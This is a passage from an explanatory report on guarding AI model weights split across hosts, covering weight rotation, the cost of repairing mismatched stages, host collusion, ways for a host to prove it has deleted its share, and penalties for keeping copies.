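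The paper's approximations imply that an attacker with 0.1% of the machines, in a system with ten copies of each of eight stages, would probably have seen every stage after about a hundred steps if the weights never changed. With the weights changing, the attacker's chance of getting a set of stages that fit together would be less than one in a million after a million steps.

Long and colleagues report that changing the weights of a 1-billion-weight Llama model every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. After 10,000 changes, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at 32-bit precision. At the lower precisions common in practice, rounding errors built up until the model became unusable, but keeping a high-precision copy on disk solved the problem. At this rate, 10,000 changes take three and a half days and a year would require over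 a million, so the test doesn't show that a model could run this way for its whole commercial life.

They also tried to repair models assembled from stages of different ages. These models began with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Further training fixed them but took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. On a training run that costs $140 million, the mismatched stages would therefore save a thief at most $56 million.

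A second, cheaper attack works if the same input passes through the model each time the attacker copies a stage. The attacker can then compare the outputs and solve for the missing matrix, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Long and colleagues argue that forcing the input to repeat is impractical and that the system can easily prevent it.

The method suits a crowd of small participants better than a few large hosts. It assumes that most participants are honest and that no coalition ever has all the stages at once. If three firms each held a third of the layers, they could agree to save their stages at the same moment, and the three files would fit together. This is the 3 of 3 case, so the group condition applies unchanged. The repair test made every layer incompatible with the next. Three hosts would have only two boundaries, so mismatched stages might take much less training to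 repair. The tests ran on single machines, with no attempt to extract data through side channels.

Retired models pose the same problem here as they do with secret sharing. Stages that hosts saved at the same time will always fit together, and a participant that keeps the discarded matrices can connect old stages to new ones.

### Can a host prove that it has deleted its share?

A host generally can't prove that it has deleted its share of an obsolete model's weights. An inspector can watch the host wipe a disk but can't rule out a copy on another disk, because making a perfect copy leaves no mark on the original.

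Cryptographers have found ways around this in special cases. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik showed how a small device can prove that it has erased its memory. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, then checks that the device has stored all of it, which leaves no room for the old contents. The verifier must know how much memory the device has and be able to stop it from sending data elsewhere, and neither condition holds for a cloud company.

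Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a form of encryption whose recipient can prove that it has destroyed the message unread. But a host would have to store its share in quantum memory, and a running model's share must be ordinary data that the host's GPUs can use continuously.

Secure hardware is the most practical option. A host could keep its share encrypted, with the key inside a processor built never to release it. To delete the share, the processor erases the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted file useless. It then signs a statement confirming the erasure. The developer must still trust the chip maker, as with any confidential computing, and hope that nobody extracted the key or the share earlier.

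Where deletion can't be proven, a penalty for keeping a share can still work, and it can be small if the weights lose their value quickly. Suppose a host thinks there is a 20% chance that in two years it will want to leak and have willing partners. If the value of its $1 billion cut falls 13-fold a year, keeping the share is worth about $1 million to it today. With a 10% chance that an audit or an informer exposes the hidden copy, a $10 million penalty makes deletion the better choice. If the value of the cut falls by only 20% a year, keeping the share is worth $104 million, and the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.
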